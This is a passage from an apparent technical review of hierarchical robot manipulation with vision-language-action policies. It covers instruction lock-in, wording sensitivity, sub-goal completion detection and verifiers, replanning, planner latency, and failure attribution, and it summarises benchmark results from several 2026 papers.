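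The inequality shows that the shortcut carries little penalty, but not that training will find it. For that, *APT* relies on the idea that a policy without language is simpler and that training favours simpler solutions. Experiments suggest that training often does find the shortcut. In *LangForce* (2026), a VLA trained without any commands succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated tabletop tasks, against 47.8% for the same model with commands. A developer couldn't tell from the 47.8% alone how little the commands mattered.

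*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) tested VLAs without the commands they had trained with. On LIBERO, success fell from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned open-source VLA. π0 depended much more on the commands, falling from 94.2% to 18.5%. In the part of LIBERO where ten tasks share one scene, all three scored about 10% or less without a command, roughly what a policy would get by always doing the same task.

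They then gave the policies new, feasible commands in scenes from their training. The table shows how often each policy carried out the command, and how often it instead did the task it had been trained on in that scene.

| Policy | Did the new task (%) | Did the practised task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

Some of the new tasks involved unfamiliar objects or several steps, so a policy could also fail them because it lacked the skill. To separate lack of skill from distraction, Fang and colleagues took 15 of the tasks and removed the object that the practised task used. Average success rose from 20% to 40%. The familiar object was a strong distraction, but the policies still failed most of the time without it.

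One remedy is to run the policy twice, with and without the command, and exaggerate the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

A value of $\omega$ above 1 gives the words more weight. This raised π0.5's success rate on the new tasks from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% when a separate network, trained only on images, supplied the prediction without a command.

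Exaggerating the effect of the command may also strengthen a different fault. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes policies that respond to the wording of a command with a familiar movement, without locating the object. Given the command "put the carrot on the plate", such a policy would reach for the carrot's usual place even after someone has moved the carrot. The paper's method therefore strengthens only the command's effect on finding the object in the image, and weakens its direct effect on movement.

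### Why fine-tuning can hurt a hierarchy

Most robots need some fine-tuning for their own hardware and tasks, and this can cause a policy to lose its ability to follow instructions. Hu and colleagues tested three low-level policies under the same planner: a small VLA trained on real robots, the same VLA after further training on demonstrations from the test simulator, and a larger VLA.

| Success (%) | Short-horizon | Long-horizon | Reasoning |
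|---|---|---|---|
| Small VLA | 63.4 | 41.3 | 66.9 |
| Small VLA, fine-tuned in the simulator | 54.6 | 7.5 | 43.0 |
| Larger VLA | 75.8 | 52.4 | 72.6 |

Practice in the test environment unexpectedly made every result worse and nearly wiped out success on long tasks. Clumsier movements can't easily explain the drop on long tasks. Success on short tasks fell to 86% of its earlier level, and long tasks involve two or three objects, so the same loss on each object would have left long-task success between 26% and 31%.

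Hu and colleagues think the likely cause is that the fine-tuned VLA could no longer handle commands worded slightly differently from those in its new training data, but they didn't measure this directly. A policy that had learned one habitual movement per scene would produce a similar pattern, since that movement can be enough for one object but not for a sequence.

In a second, more direct test, they fine-tuned π0.5 on a single instruction and used a planner to direct it on LIBERO tasks that involved two objects in turn. The fine-tuned policy succeeded 32.0% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the ordinary π0.5. It had overfitted to its one instruction and responded less to others.

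More training on the target setting can make a hierarchy worse, and the usual test may not reveal it. A policy fine-tuned on "put the carrot on the plate" may do very well when tested on that command, but in a hierarchy the policy must also respond to the planner's next command. A better test keeps the scene fixed and changes only the command.

### Breaking lock-in

Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *Breaking Lock-In*. They call the problem *lock-in* and distinguish two kinds. In *concept lock-in*, a policy trained to put bread on a plate reaches for the bread when told to put an apple there. In *spatial lock-in*, a policy trained with the right-hand cup keeps reaching right when the command is for the left one.

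Each task had its own policy, fine-tuned from π0.5 on 80 to 100 demonstrations that all had the same command. The table adds up the results on seven tasks. Three changed the object and four changed the location, and one of the location tasks also changed the label that identified the target.

| Method | Trained command | New object | New location |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETAIN | 131 of 140 | 9 of 60 | 3 of 80 |
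| DeLock | 136 of 140 | 55 of 60 | 51 of 80 |
| DeLock without prompt contrast | 137 of 140 | 50 of 60 | 0 of 80 |
| DeLock without the limit on the visual encoder | 132 of 140 | 18 of 60 | 0 of 80 |

RETAIN is an earlier method that averages the weights of the fine-tuned and original networks. It performs almost perfectly on the trained command but almost never follows a new one.

DeLock, Huang and colleagues' own method, makes two changes. During fine-tuning, it penalises the visual encoder, the part of the network that processes images, for moving far from its original weights $\theta_v^{\text{pre}}$:

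$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda \lVert \theta_v - \theta_v^{\text{pre}} \rVert^2$$

This helps the policy keep its ability to tell an apple from bread. The other change comes at run time. π0.5 produces a movement by starting from random noise and refining it in small steps, and at each step DeLock compares the refinement $v$ for the new command with the one for the trained command:

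$$v = v_{\text{trained}} + w\,(v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{trained}})$$

Suppose the trained command "put right cup to box" moves the arm 10 cm to the right and the new command "put left cup to box" moves it 8 cm to the right. The arm still goes the wrong way, but the new command has shifted its movement 2 cm to the left. Multiplying that shift by $w = 9$ gives 10 − 9 × 2 = −8, or 8 cm to the left.

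Limiting how much the visual encoder changes is enough for most new objects, and it worked better than freezing the encoder completely. New locations require both measures, probably because the policy can already see both cups but still moves in its habitual direction.

DeLock requires the trained command in advance, which is simple when there is only one. But a low-level policy under a planner may have been trained on hundreds of commands, and the system would then have to choose which one to contrast with the new sub-goal. Huang and colleagues haven't tested that, or longer tasks. They also illustrate ordinary fine-tuning only with examples, so we can't tell from the table how much worse it is than RETAIN.

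### Small changes in wording

A policy may also follow a command in one wording and fail with another. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) found that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove every time for "switch on the stove" and "fire up the stove", but 6% of the time for "turn on the stove" and 2% for "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered π0.5's success rate by 56 percentage points, and changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised π0's by 44. Watts and Cui tried hundreds of pairs of wordings, so some of the smaller differences will be due to chance, but the 98-point gap between "switch on the stove" and "switch on the hot plate" won't be.

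π0.5 was sensitive to wording mostly on tasks in its fine-tuning data, where 44% of pairs of commands differed significantly in success, against 5% for other tasks. Convoluted wording cut success on the fine-tuning tasks from 97% to 47% and had no measurable effect on the rest. This fits Hu and colleagues' suspicion that fine-tuning ties a policy to particular phrases. The apparent robustness on unfamiliar tasks may only mean that the policy barely uses the words. Watts and Cui point to an earlier benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, in which neither reworded nor nonsensical commands reduced success.

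In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), success with reworded commands ranged from 51% to 82% across models, and the models that handled visual changes best weren't always the ones that handled new wording best.

The fault may lie in the part of the network that generates movements, not the part that processes language. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines ten tasks that share one scene, so only the words distinguish them. For reworded commands, it checks whether the resulting movement is closest to the movement for the original wording or to the movement for a different task. It concludes that the language part still carries the right task, but the movement part mishandles it. If so, a larger language model inside the VLA wouldn't solve the problem.

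Watts and Cui work around the problem by rewriting the command. They scored thousands of phrasings, mostly by running them in simulation or comparing the predicted gripper movements with recorded ones. A language model then condensed the results into 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never using "dish". A model uses these rules to rewrite each instruction once, before the robot moves. On requests that people wrote in their own words, this raised π0's success from 23% to about 28% on tasks that hadn't contributed to the rules. For π0.5, it raised success on practised tasks from 93.6% to 97.8% and didn't change success on the other tasks.

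These gains are modest compared with what the best wording could achieve. When a search found the best phrase for each task, the gap between tasks with familiar and unfamiliar object names shrank from 21 points to 3. No fixed rule can capture all of that improvement, because adding "purple" to "eggplant" gained 61 points on one task and lost 30 on another. A planner could readily apply such rules because it already writes every command, but Watts and Cui tested only single instructions in simulation.

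### Steerable Policies: other ways to give a command

Sometimes no wording of a command works, as when a policy confuses a banana with a toy duck. Chen and colleagues' VLA, which they call a Steerable Policy, accepts points, gripper traces and motions as well as language. They ran three experiments on a real WidowX arm to test how much these extra kinds of command help.

In the first experiment, a person took the planner's place and could change the command at most once every two seconds, which was too slow to steer the arm by hand. When the person could use any kind of command, the robot solved nearly every task. Each kind of command used alone also did better than the whole-task sentences that ordinary VLAs receive. Points and traces worked best for objects with unfamiliar names, and motions worked best for tasks about left and right. Motions were the best single kind, partly because the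 policy responds to them sensibly. Given the command "move left" with an empty gripper, it tends to move left and down towards something it can grasp, though with two objects on the left it might pick either. The policy already had the skills for these tasks, so the choice of command limited its performance.

The second experiment replaced the person with a VLM that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned to reason briefly and then issue a command. All the systems learned from the same robot demonstrations.

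| System | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA, whole-task commands | 50.5 |
| π0.5, whole-task commands | 61.3 |
| One network that reasons in text before it acts | 77.5 |
| Steerable OpenVLA with a planner that doesn't reason | 66.7 |
| Steerable OpenVLA with a reasoning planner | 84.6 |
| Steerable π0.5 with a reasoning planner | 83.7 |

The gains over OpenVLA were largest where ordinary commands failed. Success rose from 8% to 83% when the target stood unusually high, and from 11% to 67% when the robot had to reach for ketchup, a wrench or a mallet. The lead over the single reasoning network is seven points, with a standard error of about four on each figure, so the difference could be due to chance.

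The third experiment best isolates the effect of the interface. It used Gemini 3.0 without extra training as the planner on multi-step tasks. OpenVLA alone completed 48% of the steps. It completed 64% with a planner that could send only subtasks, such as "grasp the screw", and 84% when the planner could also send motions, points and combinations of them. Both planners used the same model, history and prompt structure, so the 20-point difference comes mainly from the wider choice of commands.

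In an example from Chen and colleagues, a planner limited to subtask commands sent "grasp the screw" four times, and the robot picked up a corn cob twice and then a mushroom twice. Each time, the planner recognised the mistake and told the robot to let go, but it had no other way to direct the robot to the screw. On that task, this planner completed 30% of the steps, compared with 60% for OpenVLA alone and 80% for the planner with a wider choice of commands.

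The wider choice helps only if the planner uses it well. Sometimes the planner gave the right next subtask, but the policy picked up the object it had just put down. Telling the policy to move away first would probably have worked, but the VLM rarely discovered this. The VLM was also bad at writing gripper traces, so Chen and colleagues left them out of the third experiment.

The method also depends on varied demonstrations, because relabelling a recording doesn't add new movements. If the robot always did the same thing in a given scene, every new command for that scene is paired with the same movement, and the policy can still fit the data while ignoring the words. LIBERO's demonstrations are very uniform, so Chen and colleagues don't think their approach suits it.

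### Which form of sub-goal works best?

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-OS*, compared forms of sub-goal while keeping the rest of the network as similar as possible. They trained versions of one VLA family with three kinds of plan:

- Language plans, with the subtask, the next movement and the reasons for both, as well as object positions written as text.
- Visual plans, which use special location symbols for object boxes, the gripper's path and the place to act on.
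- Goal images, which show the scene a fixed number of steps ahead.

In *VLA-OS*, visual plans and goal images were faster than language plans and generally did better, both in task success and in how well the low-level policy carried them out. This agrees with the advantage of points for unfamiliar objects, but not with Chen and colleagues' finding that motions, which are plain words, were the best single kind of command. An important difference is that a person chose the commands in Chen and colleagues' test and could correct a vague "move left" two seconds later, whereas a network had to produce the plan in *VLA-OS*.

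Gao and colleagues compared the forms of plan on LIBERO, where Fang and colleagues found that several VLAs could complete much of the benchmark without any language input. Language plans may therefore look worse there than they would on data that requires a policy to use them. On the same benchmark, learning to carry out a plan was harder than learning to make one, whichever form the plan took.

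## How does the planner know when a sub-goal is finished?

A planner usually has to infer whether a sub-goal is finished, because the low-level policy doesn't report it. *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026) points out that most VLAs turn images and an instruction into actions but have no explicit way to signal that the instruction is complete. For example, after putting a carrot on a plate, a VLA keeps producing actions and may pick the carrot up again. Something other than the policy therefore has to end the sub-goal and, ideally, check the result.

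### Timers, predictions and detectors

Hu and colleagues tested three termination conditions on their simulated two-armed robot:

- A timer returns control to the planner after 8 seconds.
- A predicted duration comes from the planner, which estimates how long each command will take when it issues it.
- A success detector is a VLM that receives recent images and the simulator's record of which objects are touching, and judges whether the robot has carried out the command. For "put the banana in the bowl", the banana has to touch the bowl and not the gripper.

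| Success (%) | Short-horizon | Long-horizon | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 75.8 | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Predicted duration | 72.2 | 43.5 | 72.3 |
| Success detector | 74.7 | 57.4 | 80.9 |

How the planner decides that a sub-goal is finished matters little on short tasks, which need only one command. On long tasks, predicting how long each sub-goal will take works worst. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of the VLA, since the planner can't know in advance whether the VLA will grasp a carrot on the first try or the third.

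The detector's five-point lead over the timer on long tasks is less certain than it looks, because what appears to be the same timer set-up scores 58.2% in the same paper's memory experiment, slightly above the detector. The eight-point lead on reasoning tasks doesn't have this problem. The detector also relied on contact data, and Hu and colleagues didn't compare a detector without it to a timer with everything else the same.

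The length of the timer matters because each trial lasts at most two minutes. An 8-second timer allows 15 commands, but a 30-second timer allows only 4, so a robot that has to put three cubes into a cup could fail only once. Success on long tasks dropped sharply when the timer was too long. A short timer does little harm in this system because the planner looks at the scene each time and can repeat the command. But *LADDER*'s timer variant just goes on to the next sentence in a list, so a short timer would make it skip unfinished sub-goals.

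Setting a separate time for each kind of sub-goal isn't enough either. *FurnitureVLA* (2026), a study of furniture assembly with two robot arms, gave each sub-goal enough time to cover 90% of its demonstrations. This did worse than a learned progress signal on every piece of furniture, especially on one whose assembly times varied a lot.

In pick-and-place tasks, the robot's own movements are a better signal. On the WidowX arm, *LADDER*'s gripper trigger fires when the gripper has been closed for at least three time steps and then opens more than halfway. On the Franka arm, the hand must also have risen by 3 cm, and an attempt ends after 20 seconds without a release. This time limit, rather than a release, caused 68% of the switches on the Franka. The signal is also weak evidence of success, and Gao and colleagues warn that even a closed gripper doesn't confirm a secure grasp. The trigger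 would not work for wiping a table, because the robot never lets go of the cloth.

### What a wrong verdict costs

Suppose the carrot has slipped out of the gripper and lies beside the plate. If the detector outputs "done", the planner sends the robot to the spoon. The robot puts the spoon on the plate, and the list of sub-goals is now empty, but the carrot is still on the table. This one false "done" makes the task fail unless the planner rechecks the whole scene before it stops.

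Now suppose the carrot is on the plate but the check returns "not done". The robot goes back to the carrot, which wastes time and may knock it off the plate. The next check can still be correct, in which case the robot moves on to the spoon.

Frequent checks make this difference larger. If a detector checks once a second and is wrong 10% of the time, independently at each check, the chance of at least one false "done" during a five-second attempt is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Once the carrot is on the plate, the chance that the detector misses this twice in a row is only 1%.

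Hu and colleagues corrupted the output of their sub-goal completion detector at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, adding either false "done" signals or false "not done" signals in each test. At 10%, neither kind of error hurt, and success rose slightly. A few false "done" signals may have done no harm because the planner sees the scene again after every interruption and can send the robot back to an unfinished sub-goal. At higher rates, false "done" signals reduced success drastically, while false "not done" signals had a moderate effect.

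Hu and colleagues explain that the second result is probably too optimistic because they drew each error independently, so a detector that missed the carrot at one check would usually detect it soon afterwards. A real detector that misses the carrot because the arm hides it will probably miss it again a second later, since the picture has hardly changed. The sub-goal could then go on for a very long time, which does as much damage as an overlong timer.

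### Learned progress signals

Several recent systems train a network to estimate progress and wait for the signal to last before they act on it. In *GraphPoint* (2026), the planner moves on when the predicted progress exceeds 0.9 on two consecutive calls to the policy. *SurgeCount* (2026), which describes a robot that counts surgical sponges, adds a stop signal to π0 and accepts it only after it lasts 10 consecutive control steps. *FurnitureVLA* reports that removing a similar confirmation rule lowered success on every piece of furniture. Such a rule filters out brief false signals, but it can't correct an error that persists.

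A single image may not be enough to tell whether a sub-goal is finished. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve*, give the example of uncovering a block and then covering it again. When the block is exposed and the cover lies in front of it, the robot could have just finished the first sub-goal or be about to start the second. Their system, Orchestra, therefore has a separate network that takes six recent frames as input. To train it, Wen, Wang and colleagues cut demonstrations into sub-goals and labelled each frame with one of 11 steps, according to how much of the sub-goal's time had passed. A sub-goal counts as finished when the network predicts the last step.

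They compared the timing of its switches with the simulator's in 500 cases per method.

| Method | Too early (%) | On time (%) | Wrong switch at the time limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that learned only "done" or "not done" | 1.2 | 55.4 | 43.4 |
| Progress network, one frame | 12.8 | 77.0 | 10.2 |
| Progress network, six frames | 2.6 | 96.6 | 0.8 |

With the six-frame network, the robot completed 7.35 sub-goals in a row on average, against 7.37 with the simulator's exact signal, so timing errors barely limited the system. In the environment where the robot had to pick up ten objects, it managed only 2.2 successes in a row even with the exact signal, because the policy failed at the grasps. Wen and colleagues trained the network on demonstrations from the environments they tested, so it may be much less accurate on unfamiliar tasks.

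It also matters where a sub-goal is defined to end. *FurnitureVLA* normally ends a sub-goal after the arm has moved away from the assembled part. When the researchers instead defined the end as the moment the part clicked into place, the progress signal had only a few frames to cross its threshold, and at a threshold of 0.95 the robot switched to the next sub-goal before the part was seated.

### VLMs as verifiers

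A general-purpose VLM is the usual choice for checking new sub-goals because it needs no training on the task. The table shows the effect of this check in *LADDER* by comparing its timer variant, its gripper trigger, and the same trigger followed by a VLM check. The shares of sub-goals are averages over the three groups of tasks.

| | Timer (%) | Gripper trigger (%) | Gripper trigger with a check (%) |
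|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-goals lost because the system moved on too early | 43.4 | 32.6 | 3.4 |
| Sub-goals lost because the system never got to them | 0.0 | 5.7 | 21.8 |
| Sub-goals lost for any reason | 58.2 | 55.5 | 53.1 |
| Tasks completed | 18.4 | 21.7 | 25.0 |

The check nearly eliminates skipped sub-goals, but the total loss barely falls because the robot keeps trying with a difficult carrot and runs out of time before it gets to the other objects. Task success rises by only about three points. On the Franka tasks it falls from 28.1% to 25.6%, although that difference could be chance.

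The verifier also made many mistakes. Over 23,145 checks in simulation, 88.6% of its "done" verdicts were right, but it detected only 61.8% of the finished sub-goals. In one group of tasks, 4.4% of all sub-goals never started because the system was still repeating one that the robot had already completed.

To test the VLM's judgement separately from the robot's physical errors, the researchers also tested ten VLMs on still images. The models had to break 145 instructions into sub-goals and answer questions about 562 frames from recorded episodes. The table shows five of the ten models.

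| Correct (%) | Breaking down the instruction | Recognising a finished sub-goal | Recognising an unfinished one | Tracking the whole scene | Choosing a valid next sub-goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93.1 | 59.4 | 96.6 | 70.8 | 81.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1 | 72.8 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.7 | 71.1 | 86.4 | 53.2 | 85.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.3 | 68.6 | 87.9 | 61.0 | 79.8 |
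| Qwen3.8-27B | 91.0 | 76.2 | 84.8 | 58.2 | 79.3 |

These VLMs are much better at writing the plan than at tracking the robot's progress. Tracking the whole scene is a strict test, because a frame counts as correct only if the model judges every sub-goal in it correctly. A model that judged each of five sub-goals correctly 93% of the time would get about 70% of such frames right.

Gemini 3.7 Flash is the most cautious model in the table. It misses many finished sub-goals but rarely accepts an unfinished one, which suits a verifier if a false "done" is worse than a missed one. If the robot fails five attempts during a task and the verifier's errors are independent, Gemini 3.7 Flash would accept at least one of the failures 16% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

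The check is worded to prevent some typical errors. *LADDER*'s verifier prompts the VLM to count the objects at the destination, because a yes-or-no question is ambiguous when there are two identical corn cobs. An object that the gripper still holds above the plate doesn't count. If the destination is a bin whose high sides hide its contents, the VLM has to infer that an orange is in the bin when it is no longer on the table or in the gripper. This inference is wrong if the orange has rolled onto the floor.

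Asking a VLM about every frame is slow. In *Triplet2Track*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first tried a small, fast network that classifies the spatial relation between two objects, such as "on" or "over". It was right 84.3% of the time, but a relation changes in only about 2% of steps. At 85% accuracy, the network's outputs for two consecutive frames will differ at least 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5% of the time even when nothing has changed, so almost all the changes it detects would be false. Liu and colleagues therefore smooth its output over several frames and call a fine-tuned VLM only when a change still seems likely. This combination was 98.4% accurate and took 32 seconds of computation per run, while the VLM alone was 98.8% accurate and took 203 seconds. Both the network and the VLM needed only five labelled recordings of each task.

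### What the planner sees

A planner that runs on a timer has no separate verifier, so it has to judge from its own view of the scene whether the last sub-goal succeeded. Hu and colleagues varied that view while keeping the 8-second timer.

| Success (%) | Short-horizon | Long-horizon | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 67.6 | 38.8 | 69.2 |
| Image and a description by the VLM | 67.9 | 35.7 | 62.8 |
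| Image and a description based on bounding boxes | 73.9 | 47.9 | 68.5 |
| Image and a description based on contact data | 75.8 | 52.4 | 72.6 |

Asking the VLM to describe the image first didn't help, and it hurt performance on reasoning tasks. Boxes and contact data helped most on long tasks. Contact data shows whether the banana is in the bowl or still hanging above it, which is hard to tell from one camera. Hu and colleagues suggest that touch sensors might supply similar information on a real robot.

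### Retrying, reordering and replanning

Retrying a failed sub-goal immediately can use up all the time. The carrot-and-spoon task has 200 time steps on the WidowX. If the gripper never closes on the carrot, *LADDER*'s verifier looks at the scene after 45 steps and the robot tries again. Four such attempts take 180 steps, leaving 20, fewer than a typical sub-goal needs. With a limit of two attempts, the robot would still have 110 steps for the spoon. It might then return to the carrot from a different position, which could help if an awkward arm pose caused the first failures.

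More time alone wouldn't solve the problem. The gripper variant with a check had completed 42.1% of all sub-goals by the halfway point and 49.5% by the end. Half of the failed episodes made no further progress after the first 28% of their time.

PSP-Agent leaves a sub-goal after two failed movements, works through the rest of the list, and then observes the scene and plans again. This prevents endless retries of one sub-goal, but the planner must then detect which sub-goals are still unfinished. PSP-Agent failed to complete 16.2% of its sub-goals because it wrongly marked them as completed and never returned to them, and about 6% more because it stopped acting.

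VoLo replans more readily. When a sub-goal fails, its VLM writes a new list of sub-goals for the rest of the task, up to three times. VoLo completed about as many tasks as the variant that only retries, but more of its sub-goals failed because of planner mistakes (13.8% against 7.1%). Replanning can correct a bad plan, but in these tasks the original plan was usually right and the policy was failing to carry it out.

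Sometimes the robot has to go back further than the sub-goal that failed. If it has grasped the spoon instead of the carrot, repeating "lift the carrot" won't help. *CycleVLA* (2026) describes a VLM that compares the camera views with the current sub-goal and can send the robot back to the earliest sub-goal that restores the missing precondition. Here that would be reaching for the carrot, because opening or closing the gripper again wouldn't be enough.

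The robot may also have to redo something it achieved much earlier. Liu and colleagues' system keeps a list of the relations that completed sub-goals established, such as "red block on yellow block", and checks about three times a second that they still hold. If one doesn't, the system goes back to the start of its task graph and plans again from the current scene. In one real-robot test, people took the object away just after the robot had grasped it. The system succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 40% for a π0.5 fine-tuned on the same small set of robot demonstrations.

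### When the planner is slow

These checks and new plans take time, and the robot can either wait for them or keep moving. In *Toward Agentic Robotics*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much time waiting adds on simulated tasks that require memory. Episodes took 43 to 327 seconds when a VLM took part during them, and 31 to 35 seconds when the VLM had written a control program beforehand. The program monitors the images and the gripper and retries when something goes wrong, so it doesn't need the VLM for routine checks.

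Lai and colleagues then let the program call the VLM only when it detected a failure. On 50 simulated kitchen tasks, success rose from 65.6% to 77.3%, and more than half of the episodes finished without a call. The VLM had to work step by step, with a new image after each action. When it instead took over with a single untested replacement program, it made more episodes fail than it rescued. The control programs had already been revised several times on practice episodes of each task, so these results may not carry over to new tasks.

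Faster planners shorten the wait. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) cuts the number of passes through the planner's VLM from 57 to 8 per plan by predicting larger pieces of the plan at once, and planning became 8.7 times faster on a real two-armed robot. In *Long-Horizon Manipulation via Trace-Conditioned VLA Planning* (2026), the planner takes about half a second on a real robot but runs only once every 100 actions, or 10 seconds, so waiting for it would add about 5% to the running time.

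If the robot keeps moving, it follows a command based on an old image, as Helix does. In *τ0-VLA* (2026), the policy acts about 30 times a second on the latest stored sub-goal, while a separate process replaces that sub-goal about once a second. *VLALagBench* (2026) gives a formula, for action chunks, that also works here. If a result takes $L$ steps to compute and then stays in use for $H$ steps, the image behind it is on average this many steps old:

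$$\frac{H - 1}{2} + L$$

If each new sub-goal takes the full second to compute, $L$ and $H$ are both 30, and the average age is 44.5 steps, or about 1.5 seconds. The robot may still be following "put the carrot on the plate" more than a second after the carrot has landed there, which is long enough for it to pick the carrot up again. A new command can also take effect late because, as *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (2026) explains, a policy that outputs chunks of actions can follow a new instruction only when it computes the next chunk. *LADDER*'s WidowX policy carries out four actions per chunk at five a second, so this wait can add as much as 0.8 seconds.

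Work on robot navigation shows how to use an answer that arrives late. In *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026), a fast local planner keeps proposing short paths and a slow VLM picks one of them. By the time the answer arrives, the paths have changed. The robot can follow the old choice, take the current path closest to it, or let it influence the selection among current paths. If there is no valid answer, the robot relies on the local planner and stops when uncertain. In *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners* (2026), the VLM instead sends its guidance to the fast planner piece by piece while it is still reasoning.

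It is much less clear how many manipulation tasks fail because of a stale sub-goal. Hu and colleagues used static scenes and assumed that delay wasn't critical, and *LADDER* doesn't count planning delay. The closest measurement is of delay in the policy itself. In *VLA Handover* (2026), a VLA on a remote server controlled a simulated robot on LIBERO. Raising the delay from 0.1 to 1 second lowered success by 1.3 to 5.5 percentage points and made tasks take 3.6 to 5 seconds longer. The objects in those tasks stay still until the robot moves them, so the loss would probably be larger with a rolling carrot or a person reaching across the table.

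## Is a hierarchy easier to debug than an end-to-end policy?

A hierarchy makes it easier to find which part of a robot system failed, but the failure isn't always easier to fix. Suppose a robot has to put a carrot and a spoon on a plate, and the carrot ends up on the table. An engineer debugging an end-to-end policy can check the instruction, the camera images and the arm's movements. A hierarchy adds the planner's sub-goals and the verifier's verdicts. The planner was wrong if none of its sub-goals included the carrot, and the verifier was also wrong if it output "done" while the carrot lay beside the plate.

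One bad outcome can have many possible causes. In their survey *Physical AI*, Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp unsuitable, or the movement too late. An engineer needs evidence from each component to tell these causes apart. Shen and colleagues argue that TiPToP's separate modules provide this evidence, so they can trace a failure to one module and improve it without changing the rest. They consider this difficult with an end-to-end policy.

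### TiPToP's failure audit

To show this, Shen and colleagues ran 173 trials on their own robot, separately from their comparison with π0.5-DROID, and assigned each of the 55 failures to a module. The last column of the table gives the calculated success rate if every failure in that row had been a success, compared with the actual 68%.

| Cause | Failures | Share of failures (%) | Success without them (%) |
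|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping: the gripper missed or lost the object | 31 | 56 | 86 |
| Object shape: the reconstructed shape was too large or too small | 13 | 24 | 76 |
| VLM: it missed an object or drew the box wrongly | 6 | 11 | 72 |
| Planner: it found no plan in time | 5 | 9 | 71 |

These rates are upper limits, because a trial rescued from a bad grasp could still fail later for another reason. Even so, an engineer can use the table to decide what to fix first, and some of the repairs are simple. For example, one can deal with the shape errors by replacing the convex hulls with RecGen, a network that reconstructs a whole object from a partial view. This adds about 10 seconds of computation per object and leaves the planner unchanged.

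The grasping failures are harder to match to a single fix. Sometimes the grasp network gave a high score to a grasp that failed, and sometimes it proposed no grasp and the simpler backup routine chose a poor one. In both cases the trial failed because the robot never looked again. Either a better grasp network or a second look could have saved many of these trials, but the audit doesn't show how many each would have saved.

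The audit's findings also apply only to the tasks it covered. In Shen and colleagues' audit, the planner caused 9% of the failures. On *LADDER*, TiPToP found no plan for 50.9% of its sub-goals, which is about 59% of the sub-goals it failed to complete. The audit's figure is for trials and the *LADDER* figures are for sub-goals, but an engineer who relied on the audit would have worked on grasping when the planner was the bigger problem on long tasks.

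### Oracle tests

An audit depends on somebody's judgement of each failure. An oracle test instead replaces one component with a perfect or privileged version and measures how much the whole system improves. Researchers have tried this with each part of a hierarchy:

- They can replace the planner's sub-goals with true ones. This nearly doubled Hi-LeWM's success rate at 50 steps, so its planner was a major problem.
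- They can replace the verifier with the simulator's own record of what has happened. In *LADDER*'s favourable test, which also supplied the correct sub-goals, most tasks still failed, so the learned policy was the main limit.
- They can replace the learned policy with a scripted one, as Hu and colleagues did. The design of the planner then made a very large difference.

The last two tests can both be right, even though their results seem to conflict, because the weakest part changes as a system improves. Suppose the planner is right 90% of the time and the policy 50% of the time, independently, so the robot succeeds 45% of the time. A perfect planner would raise this to 50% and a perfect policy would raise it to 90%, so the policy is the part to work on. If a new policy is right 95% of the time, the robot succeeds 85.5% of the time. A perfect planner would now add 9.5 percentage points and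 a perfect policy only 4.5.

Most of these tests need a simulator or a recorded run to supply the right answer. On a real robot, a person can sometimes replace one of the levels, as in the tests of the Steerable Policy and Gemini Robotics ER 2, but only if people can read or write the sub-goals.

### The rule for assigning blame

*LADDER* goes further than an oracle test and gives every failed sub-goal exactly one cause. It has twelve possible physical causes and uses the first one that applies:

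1. If the robot achieved the sub-goal and later lost it, the cause is whatever undid it, such as the arm knocking the object away.
2. Otherwise, if the robot ever held the object, the cause is how the last hold ended, such as dropping the object on the way or putting it in the wrong place.
3. If it never held the object, the cause is that the plan never reached the sub-goal, that the gripper missed, that TiPToP found no plan, or that nothing touched the object.

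*LADDER* overrides this list if a decision by the upper level made the loss final, and counts the loss as an upper-level mistake whatever happened to the object.

Suppose the robot lifts the carrot and drops it well short of the plate. The VLM wrongly judges the step done, so the robot moves on to the spoon and never returns. This counts as a policy error under the physical list, because the robot dropped the carrot, but as a verifier error under the overriding rule, because the system moved on too early. Both descriptions are accurate, since either a firmer grasp or a correct verdict would have prevented the failure.

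The choice of rule strongly affects the results. The table compares the gripper variant of the VLA hierarchy with and without a VLM check on the largest group of tasks. The figures are shares of all sub-goals.

| | No check (%) | With a check (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-level mistakes | 34.2 | 4.0 |
| The plan never reached the sub-goal | 5.9 | 21.1 |
| All other causes | 14.1 | 23.9 |
| Total lost | 54.2 | 49.0 |

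The check saved about 5% of all sub-goals, although an engineer who saw only the first column might expect it to save up to 34%. Losses from other causes, mostly physical errors, rose from 14.1% to 23.9% even though the policy is the same in both columns. Presumably the policy had been making many of these errors all along, and the rule had counted them as upper-level failures because the system moved on afterwards.

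The losses in the second row have no obvious cause. The robot lost most of these sub-goals because it spent the time retrying earlier ones, so the problem could be the policy's failures, the recovery rule's repeated retries, or the benchmark's time limit. *LADDER* treats the losses as evidence against the policy.

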